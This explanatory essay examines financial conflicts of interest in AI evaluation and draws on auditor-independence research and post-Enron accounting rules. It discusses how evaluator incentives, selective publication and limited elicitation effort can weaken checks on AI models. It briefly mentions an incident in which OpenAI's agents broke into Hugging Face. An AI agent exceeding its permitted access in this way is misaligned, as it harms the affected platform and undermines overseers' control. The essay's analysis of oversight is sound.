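# Financial conflicts of interest in AI evaluation

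## What counts as a financial stake in judging an AI system?

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause. Developers, the companies that build these systems, use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and what to advertise about it. Customers use them to choose a product, and governments use them to decide how serious the risks are. A financial conflict of interest exists when the person or organisation judging a system stands to gain or lose financially depending on the result. Their financial stake is whatever they stand to gain or lose. It can be anything worth money, including things most people wouldn't call a bribe, such as next year's contract or a job.

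The most obvious conflict arises when a company evaluates its own AI system, as developers still often do. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, is less critical. It says a company has the best access to the relevant material but may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would, so self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. The usual remedy is to bring in outside evaluators, but they have stakes too, which are harder to see.

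### Who judges, and what for

Raters are people whom a company pays to compare or score a model's outputs. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains the model on many thousands of these choices to produce the kind of answer raters prefer, so a rater's mistakes can end up in the model. Ranking sites use the same sort of choice to rank competing models.

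Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, for example by coaxing weapon instructions out of it, so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone hostile finds it. Benchmark makers write the fixed sets of test questions used to score models, and developers publish those scores in launch announcements. Benchmarking has never been clearly separate from advertising. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some of today's evaluation grew out of efforts to market new models by their results on coding and maths tests. Developers' own employees also test models before release. They see more than anyone else, and their findings directly affect whether a model ships and with what safeguards.

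An outside evaluator is an organisation, not owned by the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, says the evaluator's job is to confirm that internal tests measure what they should and attest that the findings hold up. Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. An embedded evaluator's staff instead work inside the developer, with access to internal systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit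 that tests advanced AI agents. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that these fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines separately three activities that people loosely call "audits". In its terms, verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, and then gives assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets some standard. The intended readers are insurers, investors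 and customers who can't look inside the company themselves.

### What an evaluator can gain or lose

Owning shares in the developer is the clearest financial stake. An engineer who tests her employer's new model and owns the employer's stock gains financially if the launch goes well. Hardly anyone defends outside evaluators holding such shares, and Anthropic itself lists holding no equity in the assessed company among its criteria for an evaluator. But so many AI experts hold shares in leading developers that excluding them all could leave too few auditors, as Brundage and colleagues concede. They would bar direct holdings for lead auditors and have everyone else disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice even if they want to. Anyone with an index fund probably owns a small stake in several developers. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator,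 excludes diversified funds from the definition of "direct equity" in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which seems right, since one evaluation will barely affect such a fund's value.

A contingent fee is a payment that depends on what the evaluator finds, such as a bonus if the model passes. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation groups, rules out such fees, and so does Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

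Even if contingent fees are banned, a testing firm paid a flat fee still has a reason to please a developer that will choose a tester again next year. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the price of their lightest grade of audit at $300,000 to $600,000, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small organisations. One harsh report could therefore cost such a firm a good part of its income. A rule of thumb in financial auditing treats a client that brings in more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a possible threat to its independence. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay under that line with any of them.

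An evaluator also has a financial stake if it does, or hopes to do, other business with the developer. A consultancy that reviews a developer's safety practices and hopes to sell it a software project later could lose that sale as well as the review fee. The two kinds of work are often hard to separate. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, lists xAI and Anthropic among its past clients on its *Support us* page.

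A financial stake can take the form of a gift. Testing a large model costs money, and developers often cover the cost by giving evaluators free computing credits. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but does use "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources behind evaluations, counts a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs. It counts credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them at any time.

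When a developer's employees donate to an evaluator, the company itself pays nothing, but the donors' wealth may well rise and fall with its share price. Transluce reports that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees. The stake is less direct when an evaluator's funder owns shares in the developer. For example, an early investor in an AI company might set up a foundation that pays the salaries at a nonprofit that tests the company's models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that much of the field is funded this way, with billionaires investing in AI companies while also funding the charities behind the evaluators. Such an indirect connection may put little pressure on the evaluator. However, a foundation can be an evaluator's largest source of money, and the staff can know where that money came from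 even if no one gives them instructions.

Job prospects may matter more than any of these to the individual doing the testing. Developers pay far more than nonprofits can. A fundraising appeal for METR in the forum thread *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* described pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing" and as a limit on whom METR could hire. So a tester who impresses the developer might multiply her salary by moving there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist question in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, covered only simultaneous employment, and the recorded answer was "No".

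A financial tie to a competitor can instead push an evaluator towards a harsh verdict. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as an embedded assessor. Bak-Coleman observes that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any say in how Goodfire works. Review by rivals could become normal. According to Curi, Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models.

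Every outside evaluator has a stake in continued access to developers' models, even if it has no other financial conflict. Rules about fees or shares don't address this stake. An evaluator that can't test the next model has nothing to publish and soon has nothing to show its donors. Developers take part voluntarily and set many of the terms, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel some pressure to avoid findings that could keep them from being invited back.

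### Stakes that favour alarm

Money can make evaluators too gloomy as well as too kind, though most discussion of conflicts in this field assumes only the latter. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and advertises its own monitoring product, Watcher, on its website. A worrying result about deception is good publicity for a monitor. Apollo was also moving into embedded evaluation when it published its argument that outside testing needs embedded evaluators. The argument may be sound, and its point about internal use is a good one, but readers should know that Apollo had a financial stake in the conclusion.

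Nonprofits have a similar financial stake. METR is funded by donations, and its stated purpose is to determine whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Donors who fear that outcome will presumably give more when it seems near. Red-teamers who work for bounties have the most direct incentive, because they earn money only by finding a flaw, which makes a bounty the reverse of the usual contingent fee.

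An evaluator that works for one developer and sells safety tools to everyone else benefits most from a finding that makes AI in general look frightening but avoids criticizing its client, so there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. This is not evidence that Apollo or METR has distorted a result, but an evaluator can take no money from AI companies and still have a reason to lean one way or the other.

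### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact if nothing sways its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe it was free to judge. Conflict-of-interest rules in research usually cover both. *Conflicts of interest*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, covers judgement that "is, could be, or is seen to be impaired". Under MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Conflicts of Interest* (2020), an appearance of conflict can arise without an actual financial conflict when someone knows that a decision is likely to affect the finances of a household member or close connection, and a reasonable person with the facts would question that person's impartiality. Under METR's own test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR,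 on reading it, would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

An evaluation can be independent and still appear conflicted. METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation ended. If so, the inquiry may have been entirely independent, but many readers will still be uneasy about the connection. It is worse, and much harder to detect, when an evaluator with no conflicts on her disclosure form goes easy on a developer because she privately hopes for a job there.

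People disagree about how strict to be about appearances. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) holds METR to the standard for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under this standard, because it discloses strong social ties to AI company staff. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are the ones who know how to test these models. Both points are fair. Bak-Coleman goes further than Gyges and treats independence as ultimately a matter of how a reasonable observer would see it. That seems too strong, because a biased report on a dangerous model does the same damage whether or not anybody suspects the bias. But outsiders can't observe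 an evaluator's motives, so they have to rely mostly on appearances when deciding whom to trust.

### Who chooses, who pays, who publishes

Motives are hard to observe, but it is usually possible to find out who chose the evaluator, who paid for the evaluation, and who decided what the public got to read.

The choice of evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five firms would judge the same model in good faith, some more leniently than others. A developer free to pick among them can engage in evaluator shopping by choosing a lenient one, and the published verdict will be too favourable even though nobody distorted a finding. Payment raises the concerns about fees and renewal already described. Control over publication matters even when the answers to the other two questions are good, because an honest finding that is never published informs no one outside the company.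 Adan and colleagues' definition of independent evaluation covers this by requiring that evaluators be able to use their own judgement about methods and meaning, and to communicate what they found, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure.

Different parties often control access, funding and publication within a single evaluation. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic decided who got access, while donors paid for METR's work, apart from the free tokens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely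 state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

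## How does a stake change a judgement?

A financial stake can influence an evaluator's judgement before any redactions change what the public sees of it, even if she isn't corrupt. Some evaluators shade a report on purpose because it pays, while others favour the client without noticing. A fine may stop deliberate shading, but it does little to influence evaluators who believe their own reports. Even unbiased evaluators will produce a flattering public verdict if the developer chooses which of their results to show.

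### Shading a report on purpose

Economists tend to treat dishonesty as a bet. In this view, slanting a report is profitable when the expected gain in future business is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that would follow.

A hypothetical testing firm hopes to renew a contract worth $2 million in profit. A favourable report makes renewal 30 percentage points more likely, so shading the report in the client's favour is worth 0.30 × $2 million, or $600,000, on average. If anyone finds out, the firm loses $5 million through legal costs and the loss of other clients. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost is $250,000, and shading gains the firm $350,000 on average. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected cost is $1 million, and shading loses the firm $400,000 on average. The firm breaks even when the chance of detection is 12 per cent.

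Heavier penalties could also deter this firm in theory. But at a 5 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $12 million, and a small firm may not have that much to lose. It is probably easier to raise the chance of detection by having someone else repeat part of the work, as in the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

The calculation is crude. It leaves out that many people dislike lying and won't do it for $350,000. It also treats the firm as one person, but a tester who hopes for a job at the developer would get the gain herself, while her employer would bear most of the loss. And 5 per cent may be too high for much AI evaluation, because it is hard to prove that someone deliberately skewed a judgement on which honest experts could disagree.

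### Bias that evaluators don't notice

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it. If this is right, an evaluator could be biased and sincerely deny it.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first tested this on 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five cases on which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the rest. The difference is modest, but it came from a few words on a questionnaire, and these auditors had good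 reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment tested whether people can drop a bias when they are paid to be accurate. The researchers put 112 people, mostly young adults, into groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated over the price of a company. Each agent first advised their own client, then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. The client would never see this estimate, so an agent who had only been flattering the client could now stop without penalty. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private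 estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

Sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The agents suspected some bias but greatly underestimated it. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

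The form of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents received a flat $9, a payment that rose with their client's result, or a small base fee plus any future business the client chose to award. Even the agents on a flat fee gave estimates that favoured their clients. In a third experiment, everyone received a flat fee and some agents never met their clients, but sellers' agents still gave much higher estimates than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to one side influenced private beliefs more than money did.

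This suggests that banning contingent fees may not solve the problem. But the second experiment had only 56 agents across three payment schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. In real evaluations, money is also usually the reason the evaluator is on somebody's side.

The design has other limits. Nobody risked a lawsuit or a lost licence, and $3 is a weak incentive to think hard. The agents had also argued their client's case before giving a private estimate, whereas an outside evaluator isn't supposed to argue for a client. Still, an embedded evaluator who spends months helping a developer's staff fix problems before a launch may be in a similar position.

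The closest parallel to AI evaluation comes from the courts, where psychologists score offenders on standard scales. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score case files and misled them about who had hired them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first took free training on two scales. Three weeks later, a lawyer gave them a 15-minute pep talk and told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. Each expert then scored the same three sex offenders, and some scored a fourth.

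On the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist scored out of 40, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest effects reached 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen at a trial. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large less than 3 per cent of the time. Experience made no difference. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves, with public employees suspecting private practitioners and older experts suspecting younger ones.

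The effect was smaller on the other scale, the Static-99, which is more standardised and leaves less to judgement. If AI evaluation works the same way, a financial stake should have little effect on the marking of a multiple-choice test and a much larger effect on an opinion about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

Later findings have been less clear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each participant that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by side. However, participants on the defence side put more stress on evidence against the child's statement than those on the prosecution side did. A structured method that made participants compare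 rival explanations in a grid did not significantly reduce this difference. The sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, so they may have missed a real difference in the ratings. They also describe an earlier study in which letters from opposing sides did not produce any bias. Allegiance probably does affect judgement, but the size of the effect seems to depend a lot on the task and on how strongly people feel they belong to a side.

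### Choosing among honest results

Lawyers also look for experts who already agree with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, separate this selection effect from the allegiance that develops after hiring. Their experiment used random assignment to rule out selection, which remains possible when a developer picks its own evaluator.

Choosing which result to publish can inflate a score even when every evaluator is unbiased, and simple statistics can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose several evaluators measure the same model, and each reports the true score plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. If the developer published one result at random, the score would be right on average. If it publishes the highest, the score will be too high on average, because the highest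 result tends to include a positive error.

With two evaluators, the higher result lies above their average by half the gap between them. The gap averages 1.13*s*, so the published score is too high by about 0.56*s*. For larger groups, the formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for ranked samples reduces to:

expected inflation = *s* × *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

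Here *n* is the number of evaluators, φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single result falls below *x*. The formula multiplies by *n* because any of the *n* results could be the highest, and it raises Φ(*x*) to the power *n* − 1 because the other *n* − 1 results must all fall below the highest. It gives about 1.16*s* for five evaluators and 1.54*s* for ten.

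If a model's true score is 70 and *s* is 4 points, the highest of two results will average 72.3, the highest of five 74.7 and the highest of ten 76.2. Most of the error comes from the first few extra evaluators. When the test measures a dangerous ability, the developer wants a low score and would publish the lowest result, which is too low by the same amount on average.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because evaluators often use the same tests and tools. If half the variance in their errors is shared by all of them, the inflation from choosing the best of five drops from 1.16*s* to about 0.82*s*, but the shared error remains whichever result the developer picks. Readers could correct for the selection if they knew how many evaluations there had been and how much the results tended to vary, but usually only the developer knows this.

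After the 2008 financial crisis, economists studied the incentives behind credit ratings. Companies that issued bonds and mortgage-backed securities paid agencies to rate them and could usually choose which ratings to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, describe a model in which every agency gives an unbiased forecast. For a simple asset, the agencies nearly agree, and the issuer publishes all the ratings because investors will pay more when they are less uncertain. As assets become more complex, the ratings spread out, and past some threshold the issuer does better by publishing only the highest. An issuer might also make an asset more complex to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

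The model helps explain why inflated ratings became a serious problem only decades after issuers started paying for ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that complex securities later defaulted more often than simple corporate bonds with identical ratings. This fits their theory, but they acknowledge that pressure on the agencies could have produced the same pattern. They also argue that shopping for ratings and conflicts of interest can bias ratings independently, so fixing only one is unlikely to be enough. Shopping misleads only investors who don't know about it, because those who expected it could mark every rating down.

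AI models are closer to complex securities than to simple bonds. Two evaluators may agree about a model's score on a fixed set of maths questions but disagree about whether it would deceive its users. Shopping for a favourable evaluation should therefore be most tempting for the judgements that matter most to safety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes a simulation in which choosing the best of several submissions inflates scores, and it cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

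### Where bias enters an AI evaluation

Suppose an outside firm has to find out whether a new model can break into a company's computer network. The developer will release the model only if the firm finds that it can't, and the firm wants more work from the developer.

The evaluation firm first has to choose the tests. A firm that wanted to please the developer could leave out the kind of network on which it expects the model to do well. An honest firm might accept the developer's argument that this test is unrealistic without ever asking for a similar argument against the easier ones. The developer can also influence the choice by hiring a firm whose usual tests suit it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it,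 who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

There is some evidence that developers are selective in what they report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found their reporting weak in areas where bad results could harm a company's reputation or attract regulators. But some interviewees in the study also blamed a lack of good tests and of staff to run them, so a gap is not necessarily concealment.

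Bias is probably hardest to detect in how much effort a tester makes. A model that fails at first may succeed with better instructions, software tools or more attempts, and testers call the work of drawing out its full ability "elicitation". Someone has to decide when to stop. Suppose each new set-up has a 10 per cent chance of revealing that the model can break into a computer system. A tester who tries five will discover the ability about 41 per cent of the time, and one who tries twenty will discover it about 88 per cent of the time. Both can truthfully report that they tried several approaches. A tester who is relieved by the early failures has a reason to stop at five, while one who sells defences against AI hackers has a reason to continue. Tight deadlines have the same effect as low effort, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding very fast turnaround.

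Deliberately stopping early is also very hard to detect. The report contains no false statement, and a back-check that only reran the same five set-ups would confirm it, so the checker would have to try new ones.

A stake can also influence the threshold at which a result counts as dangerous. If the model breaks into 48 per cent of the test networks, it counts as dangerous under a threshold of 40 per cent but not under one of 50 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which threshold is right, so an evaluator's sympathies can easily decide the matter. Setting the threshold before anyone sees the score is much safer, but the developer may still have proposed the number, and an evaluation firm that wants more work may not argue very hard.

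Evaluators can also describe the same result in very different ways. "We found no evidence that the model can break into a well-defended network" and "we did not have time to test well-defended networks" could both be true of one evaluation. A firm might choose the gentler sentence to keep a client, or because months of friendly meetings have made the harsher one feel unfair. The participants in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment gave similar ratings but stressed different evidence, and an AI evaluator could likewise report a correct score but be selective about which evidence to stress. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators should at minimum keep full editorial control. This stops a developer from rewriting their findings, but evaluators may still soften the wording themselves to be polite.

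The developer can select again when results are published. If it has commissioned three evaluations, it can quote the most favourable one in its launch announcement. It can also ask to review a report before release, often for good security reasons, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that very restrictive terms could delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, so some unfavourable findings may never be written up.

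Small biases at these stages can add up. A slightly easier set of tests and a little less effort could together turn a fail into a pass, even if each choice looked reasonable when the firm made it.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Evaluators can reply that they sell credibility, and that nobody will want their reports if the public stops believing them. A firm that shaded a report to win a renewal would risk its whole business. Rating agencies made the same argument, and it has serious defenders. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, build a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. They accept that some distortion remains, because whoever buys a rating need not reveal it.

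In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. As support, the paper shows that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top AAA rating rose over the eight years before the study, other things being equal.

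By this logic, a specialist firm that depends on fees from a few AI developers is in the worst position. A donor-funded nonprofit such as METR is better placed because it could lose a developer's goodwill and still pay its staff. It would also have a lot to lose if its donors caught it going easy on a developer. Concern for its reputation probably deters such a group fairly well from crudely slanting its findings, especially now that critics comb through its disclosures.

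But a mistake damages an evaluator's reputation only if it comes to light. When a rating agency overrates a bond, the borrower may default and everyone finds out. An evaluator can wrongly judge a model safe without anyone learning of it, perhaps because nobody tried the relevant misuse before a newer model replaced it. The evaluator might lose an enormous amount if the mistake were discovered, but the chance of discovery is tiny. Evaluators also have a reputation among developers, who hire them and may prefer someone known for being easy to work with.

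Caring about one's reputation doesn't remove unconscious bias. Moore and colleagues concede that real professionals face lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which their participants didn't. But they doubt that these pressures happen to cancel out the bias, because the reasons to please a client are immediate and the penalties are distant and uncertain. And if a developer publishes only the most favourable of five honest reports, the public gets an inflated score even though all five evaluators deserve their good reputations.

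## What have the independence rules for financial auditors achieved?

Company auditors have more detailed independence rules than most professions that are paid by the people they judge. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The rules have removed many of the obvious financial stakes, although the company still pays the auditor. The evidence that the rules improved audits is weaker than one might expect after more than twenty years, and the best evidence concerns inspection of the auditors' work.

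### Why companies pay their own auditors

Shareholders in a large company can't go through its books themselves, and managers may be tempted to exaggerate profits. So shareholders want someone else to check the books, but each would prefer that another shareholder paid. The simple solution is for the company to hire one auditor with money that belongs to all of them. The company benefits too, because lenders and investors offer better terms when they trust the accounts. However, the managers who prepared the accounts traditionally had a large say in who checked them.

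When the US Congress was writing its first securities laws in 1933, it considered having government auditors check companies' accounts. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued for private firms at a Senate hearing. A senator asked who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress left the job to private firms. The European Union's 2014 audit reform, Regulation 537/2014, also left audits to private firms, but it listed "the existing system whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor" among the problems to address.

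### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over part of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Some of Enron's senior accountants had come from Andersen.

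In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but they kept it. One partner wrote in notes of the meeting that fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Enron had complained about him. Soon after the meeting, Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

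That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its past profits by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm was convicted of obstructing justice for this. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients. WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, revealed an even larger accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

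Enron brought in less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion a year. The firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from one client, but the Houston partners who ran the Enron account had built their careers on it.

### The American rules

Sarbanes-Oxley, formally *Public Law 107–204* (2002), bars an auditor of a listed company from selling that company eight kinds of service during the audit:

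- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal auditing
- management or human resources work
- broking and investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The regulator can add to the list. The auditor may sell anything else, including tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. Small jobs that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the time do not need advance approval if they come to no more than 5 per cent of what the company pays the auditor that year.

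The audit committee consists of directors who may not take consulting or other fees from the company or be affiliated with it. Under the Act, the committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay and settles disputes between the auditor and managers. The company must provide whatever money the committee decides on. Managers therefore no longer choose the auditor who checks their work, but the committee's members are still directors of the company and may also want to avoid a scandal.

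Rule 2-01, in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years and stay off that client's audit for another five. Other partners with a substantial part in the audit can serve for seven years and must then stay off it for two. The firm itself can keep auditing the same client indefinitely.

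The cooling-off period penalizes an audit firm when one of its auditors moves to a client too soon. The firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm less than a year before the new audit starts.

Rule 2-01 also has a general test, which requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts. Some relationships fail the test automatically. The firm, the audit team, their superiors, the partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all these people may not own any shares in the client. Someone who inherits shares has 30 days to sell them. Holdings through a diversified fund are usually allowed. The client may not invest in the audit firm. The auditor may not take a contingent fee from the client for any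 service, even if it charges a flat fee for the audit.

A less famous provision covers auditors' job talks with clients. A firm that audits more than 500 listed companies must require its staff to report such talks promptly. It must then take them off that client's audit at once and review the work they have already done. A rule like this would have covered the job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic.

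Before 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed each other. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision, to inspect them. It inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and review the evidence behind them, and the PCAOB publishes a report. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, and listed companies fund most of it through a compulsory fee based on their market value. A company can't reduce its fee by finding a more lenient inspector.

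### The European rules

The EU regulation covers listed companies, banks and insurers. It bans contingent fees for audits and forbids more services than the American law does, including much tax work, though member states can allow some of this. The largest difference is that whole audit firms must rotate. EUbusiness gives the limit as ten years, which member states can extend if the company holds a new tender or hires two auditors jointly.

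The EU also caps fees for the services it does permit. Once an auditor has sold a client such services for three consecutive years, the fees for them can't exceed 70 per cent of the average annual audit fee over those years. If Enron's audit fee had stayed at $25 million, this cap would have limited its payments for other work to $17.5 million, instead of the $27 million it paid. Some of that work would now be illegal under either set of rules.

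Another provision applies when a client supplies more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row. The firm must then tell the client's audit committee, which considers whether another auditor should review the work before publication. If the fees stay above 15 per cent, the firm can continue for at most two more years. Enron's fees to Andersen would have been far below this threshold. The threshold is based on the whole firm's income, so it doesn't measure how much one office or partner depends on a client.

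### Did selling other services corrupt the audit?

In 2000, shortly before Enron collapsed, the SEC adopted its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, and companies began publishing how much they paid their auditors and for which services. On average, about half of the fees were for non-audit work. Researchers could then check whether companies that bought more non-audit work had worse accounts.

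They first needed a way to measure bad accounts. Much of a company's profit comes from accruals, which are income and costs that it records before or after the cash changes hands. Managers have to estimate many of these, so they can use them to inflate profits. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from things like sales growth and the value of a company's equipment, and treat the remainder as a sign of manipulation:

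discretionary accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals

If a company reports $30 million of accruals and the model predicts $20 million, the other $10 million is "discretionary". It could come from manipulation, or from something ordinary that the model leaves out.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) applied this method to about 3,000 American companies that disclosed their fees in early 2001. Companies that spent more on non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts, as one would expect if managers were adjusting the numbers to reach a target.

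Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) disputed this in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, using a similar sample. They argued that unusually profitable or unprofitable companies have unusual accruals even if nobody is cheating, so the prediction should account for profitability. After this correction, companies that spent a larger share of their fees on non-audit work didn't have larger profit-raising accruals. That share was still linked to accruals that lower profits, which is hard to explain as an auditor letting a client exaggerate. They also found no significant link between the share and just meeting forecasts.

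DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined auditors' own decisions in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* When an auditor doubts that a company will survive another year, the audit report must include a "going-concern" warning. Clients want to avoid these warnings because they can frighten off lenders. Among more than 1,000 financially distressed companies, those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were about as likely to get a warning as those that paid less.

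This result is reassuring, but it may not apply to less visible judgements. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after an auditor raised no doubts, people notice and the investors may sue. An auditor who accepts a slightly optimistic estimate of bad debts faces little risk of that kind.

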